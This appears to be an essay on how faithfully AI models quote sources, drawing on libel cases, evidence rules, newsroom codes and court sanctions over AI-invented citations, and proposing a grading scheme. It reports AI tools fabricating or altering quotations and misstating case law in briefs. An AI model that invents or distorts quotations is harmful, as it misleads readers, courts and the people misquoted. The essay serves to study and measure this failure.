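| Two passages spliced together | A mayor on a flood: "This was a disaster." Ten minutes later, on a late budget: "I take full responsibility." | The mayor said of the flood, "This was a disaster … I take full responsibility." |
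| Introduction with the wrong speaker | A historian reads from a general's letter: "The war was worth the cost." | The historian argued, "The war was worth the cost." |
| Introduction with the wrong stance | A union leader: "It would be easy to say that the strike has failed." | The union leader conceded that "the strike has failed". |
| Introduction with the wrong target | A reviewer on last year's phone: "The battery is hopeless." | The reviewer said of the new phone, "The battery is hopeless." |

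A reader has little chance of noticing a cut qualifier, because writers quote parts of sentences all the time. An ellipsis shows that something is missing, but the reader will naturally assume that it was unimportant. A model can also splice together phrases from different parts of a source without using an ellipsis. For example, it might write that the mayor called the flood "a disaster" and took "full responsibility". Both phrases may be exact, but if the mayor took responsibility for something else, the model has invented an admission.

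Software can help with the first three faults by showing an evaluator the full sentence around a fragment, the words an ellipsis replaces, and how far apart two joined passages are in the source. A wrong introduction is harder to catch automatically because the misleading words are the model's own. A program that compares wording can't check Stossel's "boasts", for example, because the source has no corresponding text.

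### Other edits in court

Three other well-known edits have led to defamation suits in the United States. The outcomes are poor evidence of whether the edits were faithful, because the courts mostly decided other questions.

The first suit concerned *Under the Gun*, a 2016 documentary in which the television journalist Katie Couric interviewed nine members of a gun rights group, the Virginia Citizens Defense League. She asked how, without background checks, they would "prevent felons or terrorists from purchasing a gun". In the film, the members sit in silence for about twelve seconds. According to the case summary in Midpage's *VA Citizens Defense League v. Katie Couric*, they had answered for about six minutes, and the film-makers replaced the answers with footage shot while the crew was setting up equipment. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes the media critic Erik Wemple, who wrote that the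 pause gave viewers "a moment to lower their estimation of gun owners".

Couric admitted that the segment was misleading, but the group still lost. The blog Virginia Defamation Lawyer separates the question of whether the video conveyed something false from the question of whether the false message was defamatory, and the second decided the appeal. According to Justia's summary, *VA Citizens Defense League v. Couric, No. 17-1783 (4th Cir. 2018)* (2018), the Fourth Circuit held that the edited footage did not amount to defamation under Virginia law. Looking stumped by a question may not damage a person's reputation enough to support a lawsuit, but the video was still misleading because the members were not stumped. A model would make the same error if it read a transcript containing a long reply and wrote that the witness "had no answer".

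The law professor Alan Dershowitz lost his suit against CNN on a different ground. In January 2020 he was defending President Trump in the Senate trial over claims that Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden. Senator Ted Cruz asked whether it mattered if there had been a quid pro quo, a trade of one favour for another. Dershowitz replied that such a trade would be unlawful only "if the quo were in some way illegal". He then argued that the Senate could not remove a president for doing something to win re-election if the president also believed it was in the public interest. Near the end of his answer, he contrasted this with a president demanding a "million-dollar kickback", which he called "purely corrupt".

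CNN's commentators described the argument much more broadly. Paul Begala wrote that it would make presidents "immune from every criminal act". Dershowitz complained that CNN had deliberately edited out the limits he put on his argument. Law & Crime reports that a federal judge allowed the case to go ahead in May 2021. But after the two sides gathered evidence, the trial court granted CNN summary judgment, and the Eleventh Circuit agreed in 2025.

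In *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc*, Judge Grant based the appeal ruling entirely on actual malice. The commentators had all testified that they believed what they said, and Dershowitz had no evidence to the contrary. Two of them had posted criticism while he was still speaking or soon afterwards, which made it hard to argue that CNN's managers had told them what to think. CNN had also aired the full video and invited him on air twice to explain himself. Grant called the commentators' belief sincere "if mistaken or even overwrought", but she did not decide whether they had described Dershowitz's argument correctly.

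Dershowitz then asked the Supreme Court, in his *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025), whether systematically leaving out a speaker's qualifying words is itself proof of actual malice. The ABA Journal reports that the justices declined to hear the case. That refusal leaves the lower court's decision standing but doesn't endorse its reasoning, so the question remains open.

### Trump v. BBC

The most famous recent splice is in *Trump: A Second Chance?*, a BBC documentary broadcast in Britain a week before the 2024 US election. It showed a clip of about twelve seconds from Trump's speech on 6 January 2021, before his supporters stormed the Capitol. In the clip, Trump tells the crowd they are going to walk to the Capitol and he will be with them, and continues, "And we fight. We fight like hell".

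In *Trump Wins Major Ruling in Defamation Lawsuit Against BBC*, the law professor Turley (2026) reports that in the earlier passage Trump told his supporters they would walk to the Capitol and "cheer on our brave senators and congressmen and women". The line about fighting came 55 minutes later, when he was discussing his suspicion that something was wrong with the election. The clip also rearranges the earlier passage. In Turley's transcript, Trump says "I'll be there with you" before he mentions the Capitol. The BBC also left out a part of the speech where he asked his supporters to protest peacefully.

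The BBC apologised, and its director-general and head of news resigned, but it denies defaming Trump. On 10 November 2026 Judge Jeffrey Kuntz, in Florida, refused to dismiss the defamation claim. Irish Legal News' *Judge allows Trump's defamation case against BBC to proceed* quotes him as writing that the edit "was not trimming around the edges but creating something different". Kuntz was explaining why the BBC might have known that the clip was untrue, not ruling on what it meant. He had to assume that Trump's allegations were correct, and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump defamation lawsuit against BBC may continue, judge rules* notes that he did not decide whether Trump had proved them.

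The BBC's lawyers have argued that a clip of less than 15 seconds in a balanced, hour-long film is evidence against actual malice, according to Insurance Journal's *BBC Defends Documentary Targeted by Trump in $10 Billion Suit* (2026). That may help the BBC rebut the claim of malice, but it does little to defend the quotation, because balanced coverage elsewhere in the film would not tell viewers that the BBC had assembled Trump's sentence from separate parts of the speech.

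The latest ruling is about jurisdiction. The BBC appealed, arguing that a Florida court has no power over a programme shown only in Britain (von Lehe, *BBC Fights Back After 'Surprise' Decision in $5B Trump Lawsuit*, 2026). The Eleventh Circuit rejected the appeal in early December (Claims Journal, *BBC Loses Long-Shot Appeal to Throw Out Trump Defamation Lawsuit*, 2026). Earlier in the case, a judge set a provisional trial date of 15 February 2027 (PBS, *Trump's lawsuit against the BBC will to go to trial in 2027*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the clip defamed Trump.

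### The rule of completeness

Courts have another rule about partial quotation, called the *rule of completeness*. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 106, if one side in a trial introduces part of a statement, the other side can insist on introducing any other part "that in fairness ought to be considered at the same time".

Suppose a defendant told the police, "That's my knife, but I lost it in March." If the prosecutor reads out only "That's my knife", the jury will take it as something close to a confession. Rule 106 lets the defence require that the jury hear the rest immediately. The rule also covers other statements that the jury needs to hear alongside the first, and since a 2023 amendment it has applied to unrecorded spoken remarks.

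The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that words taken out of context can mislead and that a correction later in the trial may come too late to repair the damage. The second concern applies well to models. A chatbot may link to the full document, but a reader who has already formed an impression from the quotation has little reason to click. Stossel's apology came seven weeks after the clip, and some of the original viewers must have missed it.

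Rule 106 suggests testing a model's quotation by asking whether the omitted words would change what the reader concludes. An evaluator can do this in three steps.

1. Read only the quotation and the model's introduction, and write down what a reader would conclude about what the speaker said, did or believes.
2. Put back what the model left out. This includes the rest of the sentence, anything behind an ellipsis, and any passage that limits the remark or shows who is speaking and about what.
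3. Decide whether the reader would still reach the same conclusion.

A quotation with exact words is still unfaithful if restoring the missing context would change the reader's conclusion in a way that matters. This test applies the comparison *Masson* uses for altered wording to missing context.

The conclusion in the first step has to be about the speaker. Otherwise the evaluator will repeat the trial judge's error in *Price*, since a viewer who learns about the imaginary man will still think that Price is rich. But that viewer will no longer think Price was boasting in the clip, so the clip fails. The silence in Couric's film also fails, because nobody who heard the group's six minutes of answers would think it had none. The Fourth Circuit found no defamation, but a quotation can fail this test without harming anyone's reputation.

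Someone who watched only the BBC clip would conclude that Trump had told the crowd, in one continuous statement, to go to the Capitol and fight. The clip left out the 55 minutes between the two remarks. A viewer who heard the missing part could still blame Trump for the riot, but would have to base that judgment on what he actually said. Trump's critics might object that the clip did not change their opinion of the speech, which many lawmakers thought had incited the riot, but that opinion is about the speech as a whole.

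Whether missing context makes a quotation misleading can depend on how the model introduces it. Suppose a model quotes only Dershowitz's statement that something a president does to get elected, "in the public interest", cannot lead to impeachment. If the model introduces this as an argument that presidents may trade favours partly for electoral gain, his remark about an illegal quo narrows the claim, but most of it still holds. If the model introduces the same words as an argument that presidents may commit any crime, the remark contradicts that claim. Dershowitz made the remark two paragraphs before the statement about elections, so an evaluator who restores only the neighbouring sentences would miss it.

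### Every quotation leaves something out

One objection is that no quotation could pass this test, because quoting means selecting, and a speaker who dislikes a quotation can nearly always find another sentence that the writer should have included. A model trained to avoid every such complaint would have to reproduce whole documents, which would be useless to someone who asked for a short answer.

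But the test requires a model to include only the context that would change the reader's conclusion. If a senator gives three reasons for opposing a bill and the model quotes one, the reader still knows that she opposes it. The model fails only if it suggests that this was her sole reason, or if she gave the reason in order to reject it. The drafters of the 2023 amendment set a similar limit on Rule 106. They explained that the rule lets in parts the other side left out only if they correct a misleading impression, not if they merely contradict the other side's evidence.

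A harder objection to answer is that people can read the full context and still disagree. Moments after Dershowitz's answer, The Washington Post's live blog reported that he thought a president was immune "if he views his reelection as in the public interest". Journalists covering the trial live had presumably heard the limits he set and thought they made little difference. If most readers of the whole answer got the same impression, a short quotation that gave it would pass the test, whatever Dershowitz thought of the quotation.

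Those journalists may not be typical readers, though. Grant attributed the similarity of the coverage to "ideological lockstep", and people who already distrust a speaker are likely to discount his qualifications. An evaluator should give the full passage to readers with no stake in the dispute. If they disagree about what it means, the evaluator cannot fairly call either reading a misquotation, but can still fault a model that presents one of them as beyond dispute. The model could avoid most of this problem by also quoting the limit, which in Dershowitz's case would take one more sentence.

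## Choosing how strict the standard should be

In *Masson*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided when an altered quotation is false enough to support a libel claim. Justice Kennedy, writing for the Court, tied the rule to the purpose of libel law, which since the late sixteenth century has been to compensate people for damage to their reputations. He reasoned that a writer who changes someone's words without materially changing the meaning does no such damage. A quotation can pass this test and still be bad, so an editor could agree with Kennedy and tell the writer to fix the words anyway.

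Libel law also doesn't cover many misquotations that mislead readers badly. Suppose a botanist writes that a tree grows to 30 metres, a model quotes her as saying 13, and a gardener plants one next to his house. The botanist's reputation is no worse, so she has no claim, and the gardener has none because the false statement wasn't about him. A misquoted medical guideline has no reputation to damage, and nobody can bring an American libel suit over a false quotation from Abraham Lincoln, because he is dead.

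Excessive strictness also does more harm in court than in model evaluation. A judge who punishes harmless misquotations could ruin a small newspaper and frighten others away from true stories, whereas a model whose harmless misquotation is rejected only has to copy the sentence again or paraphrase it.

### Kennedy's reasons for leniency

Kennedy drew his practical reasons from interviewing, where writers reconstruct remarks from notes, punctuate speech and tidy up rambling. He argued that journalism would have to change radically if every alteration counted as a falsehood. These reasons are weak when a model copies written text from its prompt.

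Such a model has nothing to reconstruct, much like Malcolm with her tapes. Kennedy counted the tapes as evidence against her. He noted that she had no tight deadline, so unlike a reporter on a breaking story, she could not claim that she had no practical way to check her draft. Malcolm still had many hours of recordings to search, whereas a program can compare a quotation with a web page in a fraction of a second. Current models can also meet an exact-words rule, as the best ones almost always did in the Johns Hopkins study.

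Punctuating speech requires choices, and Kennedy pointed out that a wrong one can distort a remark whose meaning depends on which word the speaker stressed. "We didn't close the school because of the complaints" could mean that the school stayed open, or that it closed for some other reason. A listener can usually hear the difference, but a reporter has to convey it in writing. When the source is already written, its author has made these choices, well or badly, and the model only has to keep them unchanged.

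Written text seldom needs tidying, because its author had the chance to tidy it. Any roughness that remains may be informative. If a minister posts a furious, misspelt message at two in the morning and a model quotes it in clean prose, the minister will seem calmer and more careful than in the original post.

Kennedy also doubted that courts could separate tidying from other changes without asking about meaning. He was right about speech, but an evaluator working with written text can avoid the problem by having a program reject every difference that remains after normalisation.

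### Where the reasons still apply

Some of Kennedy's reasons also apply when a model works from a recording or from the rough output of speech recognition software, because it has to add punctuation and decide what to do with false starts. The official transcribers who produce Hansard, the record of debates in the UK Parliament, leave out repetitions and correct obvious mistakes, so a member's words in Hansard can differ from those on the video. A model that quotes Hansard should match it exactly and name it as the source. If a model's quotation differs from an automatic transcript, the model may have corrected an error, and an evaluator may need the recording to find out.

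Scanned documents cause similar trouble. In a digital copy of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson* opinion, the name of an earlier case, *Gertz*, appears as "Genz" in one place and "Geriz" in another. The real source is the printed page, so a model that writes "Gertz" has quoted correctly, but a program that checks the quotation against the digital text will mark it wrong. A model should correct scanning errors only where the printed word is obvious. It can infer that "Geriz" should be "Gertz", but it can't tell from the text alone whether a dose of 3 mg was 8 mg on the page.

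A translation cannot match its source word for word, but when a word has no good equivalent, the model can print the original beside the translation. The Spanish-language newspaper that quoted the mayor of Elizabeth as calling people "cerdos" could have printed his English word, "litterbug", beside it so that readers would know he had not called anyone a pig.

A model that quotes from memory most resembles Kennedy's interviewer with sketchy notes, because both have to reconstruct the words. But the interviewer heard the conversation and may know which parts they remember poorly. A model can often look the passage up instead. If it can't, it should leave out the quotation marks, as Justice White advised unsure reporters to do.

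### Exact words or some tolerance

An exact-words rule spares everyone from judging whether a change matters. A tolerant rule leaves that judgment to the model that alters the quotation, and the judgment will be wrong if the model has misread the source. Readers can't correct the mistake because they can't see an unmarked change. A change can also start to matter when someone reuses the quotation. Swapping "savage" for "drastic" may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a strike is over, but it does once they paste the quotation into an article about the union leader's rhetoric.

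Supporters of tolerance can reply that exact quotation is sometimes useless. A reader who hasn't seen the previous paragraph can't tell who or what "She told them it was theirs" refers to, and a typing error in the source may distract readers. A strict rule might also push models towards quoting only two or three words at a time, which are easy to copy correctly but also easy to take out of context. A model that isn't allowed to edit a long sentence may quote only half of it and leave out a condition stated in the other half.

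Writers solved most of this long ago with square brackets and ellipses, which show readers where a quotation has been changed. "[The judge] told [the tenants] it was theirs" is clear, and every word outside the brackets is the source's own. Brackets make a sentence uglier, but if the result is unreadable, the model can paraphrase instead.

A marked change can still mislead, though. A model could put a false name in brackets or use an ellipsis to leave out a "no". So a sensible default for written sources is that the words in quotation marks must be exact apart from marked changes, and those changes must not alter the meaning. *Masson*'s test then applies to brackets, ellipses and any context the model has left out, but unmarked rewording is no longer acceptable even if it passes the test.

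### AI quotations in court filings

Lawyers quote judgments because legal arguments often depend on a judgment's exact words. Under Rule 11 of the US federal courts, which Delaware's Court of Chancery largely copies, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry. The rule protects judges, who rely on what lawyers tell them, and opponents, who otherwise have to spend time and money searching for quotations that no court wrote.

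The standard for court filings is stricter than libel law in two ways. First, Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) reports a ruling that attributing a non-existent quotation to a real case violates Rule 11(b), whether or not anybody's reputation suffers. Second, the violation in that case was failing to check, not intending to deceive, and a public figure suing for libel would have to prove much more than a failure to check.

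*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over the advance payment of legal fees, raised the question of what a lawyer must do after an opponent finds invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants told the court that it contained invented citations and quotations. The next day, the lawyer who had signed the brief admitted that he had used an AI tool to revise it and that nobody had properly verified the citations. He attributed this failure to a paralegal's review. He also filed a corrected version.

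The correction removed the quotation marks from the false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real case about using company money for personal benefit, for the principle that people who manage a company on others' behalf nearly always have a financial stake aligned with the company's. That idea does not appear in the case. When the defendants objected again, the lawyer complained that they should have discussed the errors with him before going to the court, and insisted that his authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

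In an order of 1 July, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that the lawyer's response had "compounded" the problem because he had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis". She saw nothing for the two sides to negotiate when a lawyer has given a court false citations. She ordered the lawyer and his firm to show why she should not punish them, and to explain why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the flawed law.

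Both apologised that month and asked her not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. She ruled on 13 November. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that she ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He had been testing Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, and had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Will spared the firm because it had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer's clients had already won the fee dispute in February.

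Removing the quotation marks fixes a misquotation only if the sentence that remains is an accurate paraphrase. In quotation marks, the *Perconti* sentence made claims about both the court's words and its reasoning, and removing the marks withdrew only the claim about the words. A developer could easily build the same mistake into a chatbot by having a program strip the marks from any quotation it can't find in the source. The answer would then contain no false quotations, but it might still misreport what the source said, and the reader would have one less reason to be suspicious. A person or another program still has to check the remaining sentence against the source.

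A court in Oregon had already rejected this kind of correction before Judge Will did, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. According to Vaquill, a legal data company, the lawyers in that case deleted invented cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that had rested on them, and the court called this a coverup. The blog Delaware Litigation (2026) recommends that lawyers who find such an error promptly file a completely correct version, take full responsibility, and explain how the mistake happened.

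### "Paraphrased rather than verbatim"

A year earlier, Will had heard a more direct appeal to substance from Daniel An, who was representing himself. An had asked her to make a company hand over documents, and his motion quoted one decision as holding that "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery", meaning that one side can't suspend the exchange of evidence on its own. Will (2025), in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*, found that the decision was about an arrest warrant for contempt and did not contain the sentence. She searched a database of American state and federal cases for it and found only An's own motion.

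An replied that although some of his quotations were "paraphrased rather than verbatim", the principles were "directly relevant and on point". Will called this untrue. She had been inclined to reject the motion but let him refile it. She instead rejected it for good because he had defended the quotations rather than being frank about them.

An's reply sounds like an appeal to substantial truth, but it fails even that generous standard, because a judge can't compare the substance of a quotation with a passage that doesn't exist. The sentence about suspending discovery may well state Delaware law fairly, but An had presented it as the words of a particular court.

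Suppose he had been right, and the decision had made the same point in different words. Under *Masson*, the difference would probably have been immaterial. In a court filing it should still count as an error, since the other side may want to argue about the court's exact words, but judges might reasonably treat it as minor if the lawyer corrected it at once. Penalties seem to depend heavily on what the lawyer does next. Vaquill quotes a federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient had she been more forthcoming. In *Ader*, according to the American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, counsel first denied using unvetted AI and later admitted it. The court made him and his clients pay the costs that the fake quotations had caused the other side.

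### How common false quotations are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. According to Vaquill, it had 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. Of the American entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. The median sum in American entries that involve a lawyer and record an amount of money is $3,000, so the penalty in *Leiske* was ordinary.

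Charlotin's database lists false quotations separately from invented cases and misrepresented ones. In a January 2026 version, ten of the 50 most recent decisions involved a total of 22 false quotations. If the same share of decisions held across the whole database, there would be about 440 such decisions by October, but this is a rough guess based on two weeks of rulings.

The number combines altered quotations with fabricated ones, because the category, as Burton describes it in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, includes wrong attributions, inaccurate wording and quotations that don't exist. It is probably also an undercount. In 47 of those 50 decisions, somebody had cited a case that doesn't exist, which an opponent can discover by searching for its name. To catch an altered sentence from a real case, the opponent has to open the case and read it. Altered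 quotations are therefore likely to be more common in filings, relative to invented cases, than they are in the database.

### Newsroom rules

News agencies are stricter with quotations than *Masson* requires. The Associated Press tells its journalists not to alter quotations at all, even to correct grammar or word usage. It tells them to paraphrase a remark that is ungrammatical or unclear, and to leave it out if they can't paraphrase it accurately. Even the rule Masson himself proposed let writers correct grammar. The Reuters handbook calls quotes "sacrosanct" but lets journalists delete a redundant word or clause if the sense stays the same.

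Both rules make sense especially for a news agency. Hundreds of newspapers print its reports without speaking to the person quoted, so one reporter's small improvement to a quotation becomes the version everybody has. A chatbot with millions of users is in a similar position.

Reuters treats translation differently, asking for idiomatic translations that keep the tone of the original. It also warns journalists about translating a quotation back into the speaker's own language. If a French politician gives an interview to an American newspaper, a French version made from the English will almost certainly be wrong, so Reuters prefers reported speech. The same advice would apply to a model that finds a British minister's words only in a German article.

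Britain's press regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), takes a looser approach. It enforces the Editors' Code, which has no separate rule about quotation marks. The code requires newspapers to take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information, and to correct significant inaccuracies promptly. Someone who wants a correction to a paraphrase in quotation marks therefore has to show that the difference from the original words is significant, which is close to Kennedy's question about material change.

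British headlines also often use quotation marks to attribute an accusation to someone without giving their exact words, as in "Minister 'misled MPs'". Regular readers know the convention and can find the real quotation in the article. If a model relies on the headline and writes that an opponent said the minister "misled MPs", it turns a loose summary into a direct quotation. It should quote the body of the article instead.

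### The Böll decision

German law starts from the speaker's right not to have statements attributed to them that they did not make. The leading case concerned the novelist Heinrich Böll. In November 1974 left-wing militants killed Günter von Drenkmann, the president of West Berlin's highest court. In a television commentary soon afterwards, the journalist Matthias Walden accused intellectuals of having prepared the ground for the violence. He quoted Böll as calling the constitutional state a "dung heap" and seeing only remnants of rotting power, defended with "rat-like fury" (both phrases are translated). Much of the second quotation came from a speech Böll gave in 1966 about the freedom of art.

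Böll sued, and an appeals court in Cologne awarded him 40,000 marks. Germany's highest civil court overturned the award, but in June 1980 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that doing so had violated Böll's rights. It held that free speech does not protect incorrect quotations. It reasoned, much as Kennedy would eleven years later, that a critic who quotes someone offers a fact as proof of the criticism, and that a quotation is especially damaging because it uses the speaker's own words against him.

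The civil court had asked whether an average listener could have understood Böll's remarks as Walden presented them. The Constitutional Court rejected that test because it would let a critic pick one possible reading of an ambiguous remark and present it as what the speaker said. Critics may still interpret such a remark, but they have to make clear that the reading is their own.

Kennedy rejected much the same test when he refused to protect rational interpretations presented in quotation marks. The German decision is more useful to someone designing a chatbot because the court also explained what the writer should do instead. Walden could have said that he took Böll's speech as an attack on the constitutional state. Viewers would then have known that they were hearing Walden's opinion, and could have looked up the speech and disagreed. A model can mark its own interpretation by writing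 "this seems to mean" outside the quotation marks.

*Masson* also bears on whose understanding counts. Its test is how the printed words affect a reasonable reader, and an evaluator should read the model's answer that way. But the evaluator should read the source for what the speaker was saying in the setting where they said it, and shouldn't rely on a hostile listener's first impression, even if many other people share it.

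### Which changes to allow

The right standard depends on the source and the use, but it is usually to copy exactly and mark any changes. American lawyers sometimes add "(cleaned up)" to a quotation to show they have removed clutter such as internal citations and brackets. This is honest, but readers can't see where the changes are, so a model would do better to mark each one. The table sets out rules that a developer or evaluator could adopt. Every change the rules permit must also preserve the meaning.

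| Use | Permitted changes | Required markings |
|---|---|---|
| Written text in the prompt | Formatting, such as line breaks and footnote numbers | None for formatting; brackets around added or changed words; an ellipsis for omitted words |
| Judgment quoted in a court filing | The same | The same, plus the page number and a note of any added emphasis |
| Typing error in the source | Correction, if the intended word is obvious | Brackets around the correction, or "[sic]" after the uncorrected error |
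| Official transcript of speech | Formatting only | The transcript's name; brackets and ellipses as for other written text |
| Recording or automatic transcript | Punctuation; removal of "um" and similar sounds; corrections checked against the recording | An ellipsis for omitted words; "automatic transcript" if nobody has checked the recording |
| Scanned document | Restoring the printed word | None if the page image confirms it; brackets if it is a guess |
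| Translation | Whatever the new language needs to convey the same passage in the same tone | "Translated from", with the language; the original word where no good equivalent exists |
| Text recalled from memory | Any rewording that keeps the gist | No quotation marks; a note that the wording is from memory |
| Interpretation of an ambiguous remark | None inside the quotation marks | The interpretation outside the marks, labelled as the writer's own |

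## Turning the standard into an evaluation

A developer choosing between two models may want to know which quotes more faithfully, and graders can only answer that if they mark thousands of quotations in the same way. For part of this, graders can use Judge Kozinski's questions in *Masson* about exact words, accuracy and materiality, which also apply to a model's quotations.

### What to keep from libel law

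An evaluator should still compare the quotation's meaning with the original's, but mostly ignore harm to reputation. In his U.S. Supreme Court dissent, Justice White imagined that Masson had said his mother spoiled him as a child, and that Malcolm quoted him as saying his parents did. White thought a judge would dismiss a claim over that change because it isn't libellous. But a biographer who relied on the quotation would wrongly report that Masson's father spoiled him too, so the evaluator should record the change.

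Developers can still consider the risk to reputations when deciding what to fix first. A false quotation in which a living person admits to a crime can seriously harm that person and lead to a lawsuit, so it deserves attention before a misquoted restaurant review.

A grader can mark a quotation wrong without settling whether the model "knew" it was wrong. But to fix the error, the developer needs to know whether the source was in the model's prompt, which the grader can usually check in a log.

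Libel law also gives publishers the benefit of the doubt. The plaintiff has to prove that a statement is false, and a public figure needs "clear and convincing evidence" of actual malice. Those rules protect free speech, which isn't at stake when a grader marks a model's answer. If a model presents words as exact and nobody can find them, it shouldn't get credit for them.

Some courts also consider how much harm a false statement adds to that done by the rest of the publication. Judge Alarcon had used this "incremental harm" doctrine against Masson. Justice Kennedy held that the First Amendment doesn't require it and left California free to adopt it. Graders should not use it, because a worse misquotation nearby doesn't make a bad quotation more faithful.

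Kennedy quoted a California rule that the test of libel "is not quantitative", so a single sentence in a long text can be libelous. If every quotation counts equally, an answer with nine perfect quotations and one invented confession would score 90%. A developer should therefore also report how many answers contain at least one serious misquotation.

### The grading scheme

A grader can work through five steps in order.

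| Step | Question | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact words promised | Would a reader take these words as the source's own? | Promised; not promised; unclear |
| 2. Source found | Which passage do the words come from, and who said them? | Found; wrong speaker; fabricated; source unavailable |
| 3. Words matched | Do the words match, apart from permitted and marked changes? | Verbatim; marked change; unmarked change |
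| 4. Meaning kept | Would the changed words give a reader a different idea of what the speaker said, did or believes? | Same; material alteration; disputed |
| 5. Context kept | Would the missing context, or a fairer introduction, change that idea? | Kept; misleading |

If the answer doesn't present the wording as exact, the grader checks it as a paraphrase. If a quotation is fabricated, the grader stops at step 2. If it is verbatim, the grader skips step 4 but still applies the omitted-words test in step 5. "Disputed" is for changes that careful graders still disagree about after discussion, because forcing a verdict would make the results look more certain than they are.

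Graders need to distinguish "fabricated" from "source unavailable". *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested how well models detect false citations in excerpts from legal briefs. The models could search CourtListener, a free database of American judgments that doesn't contain every case. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A grader who treats a failed search as proof of fabrication will make the same mistake with paywalled articles and deleted web pages.

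The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* already has four labels for bad quotations: fabricated, altered, misleadingly attributed and badly signposted. They are easy to apply, and journalists developed them from real errors. For example, the label for misleading attribution covers an answer in which Perplexity quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that he was a cousin of US vice president JD Vance. In the five-step scheme, this omission is a fault of context.

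The toolkit's "altered" label is too broad, however, because it covers any quotation that only partly matches its source. It would apply equally to a quotation that changes "can't" to "cannot" and to the drug sentence that lost its "no".

Liu and colleagues come closer to separating wording from meaning. They made "verbatim misquotes" by replacing one or two words with synonyms, for example changing "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". For "content misrepresentation", they changed what a brief said a court had decided. Neither category includes a quotation whose altered words change its meaning, so a checker could do well on both without being tested on the most serious kind of misquotation.

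The simplest solution is to grade each quotation separately for wording and meaning. Price's yacht speech passes on wording but fails on meaning. The reworded drug sentence fails on wording but passes on meaning, and the version without "no" fails on both.

Suppose a model produces 200 quotations presented as exact. It copies 180 verbatim, but four of those mislead because they lack context. Another 14 have unmarked changes, five of them material, and six are fabricated. The model fails on wording in 20 cases, or 10%. It seriously misleads the reader in 15 cases, or 7.5%, counting the four that lack context, the five with material changes and the six fabrications. The developer should publish both percentages and the counts behind them. Averaging the percentages would let a model offset reversed findings by copying punctuation accurately.

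### Measuring the effect on readers

Step 4 is the hardest to grade consistently. A grader who has seen both versions knows which words changed and may give those changes too much or too little weight. White similarly objected that the majority's rule in *Masson* had judges measure the difference between two versions from their own point of view, when they should ask how a jury could see it.

An evaluator could avoid this by measuring the effect on a reader's mind, which Kennedy asked about. The method below is an illustration, not a statement of the law, since no court calculates anything like it.

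One group of people reads the quotation as the model presented it, including the introduction. Another group reads the source passage with enough of the surrounding text to follow it. Both groups then answer the same yes-or-no questions about what the speaker said. For question *i*, let *q*ᵢ be the share of quotation readers who answer yes, and *s*ᵢ the share of source readers who do. The score is the largest difference on any question:

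*D* = max |*q*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

*D* is 0 if the two groups gave the same pattern of answers. It is 1 if, for at least one question, everyone in one group said yes and everyone in the other said no. The evaluator treats the alteration as material if *D* reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose a housing minister says, "I voted for the scheme, and I'd vote for it again, but it hasn't built as many homes as we hoped." A model quotes her as saying, "I voted for the scheme, but it hasn't built as many homes as we hoped." The model drops six words without an ellipsis. The evaluator recruits 200 people and shows each version to 100 of them. The results in the table are invented.

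| Question | Yes, quotation readers | Yes, source readers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did she vote for the scheme? | 98% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Did the scheme build fewer homes than she hoped? | 97% | 95% | 0.02 |
| Does she regret her vote? | 46% | 5% | 0.41 |
| Does she blame someone else? | 12% | 9% | 0.03 |

The score is 0.41, so the alteration is material at a threshold of 0.2. The average difference is only 0.12 because three of the questions concern things the model got right. The score uses the largest difference because adding more questions like those would lower the average further, however badly the quotation misled people about her regret.

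If the evaluator uses the largest difference, chance alone can make a perfect quotation fail. Suppose every reader in both groups has a 50% chance of answering yes. With 100 readers in each group, the difference will exceed 0.14 about one time in twenty. If the evaluator asks ten such questions and the answers are independent, the probability that at least one difference exceeds 0.14 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. With a threshold of 0.14, about two in five perfect quotations would then fail.

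Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) faced the same problem in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* when they compared people's answers with those of models on 25 legal questions. One of their measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is also a largest difference. For each possible numerical answer, they calculated the share of each group that answered at or below it, and the statistic is the widest gap between the two shares. To allow for asking many questions, they used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false result by the number of questions.

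With ten questions, the same correction raises the cut-off from 0.14 to about 0.20 for groups of 100. For groups of 400, the corrected cut-off is about 0.10. The evaluator can check these figures by randomly splitting the source readers into two halves and comparing them, since any difference between the halves is noise.

The score also gives sensible results for ambiguous sources. Suppose half of the source's readers think a senator was joking, while everyone who reads the model's quotation thinks he was serious. The score is 0.5, even though the model's reading is reasonable. Kennedy's rejection of the rational interpretation test leads to the same result, because the model has replaced the senator's ambiguous words with its own reading.

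### Choosing readers, questions and a threshold

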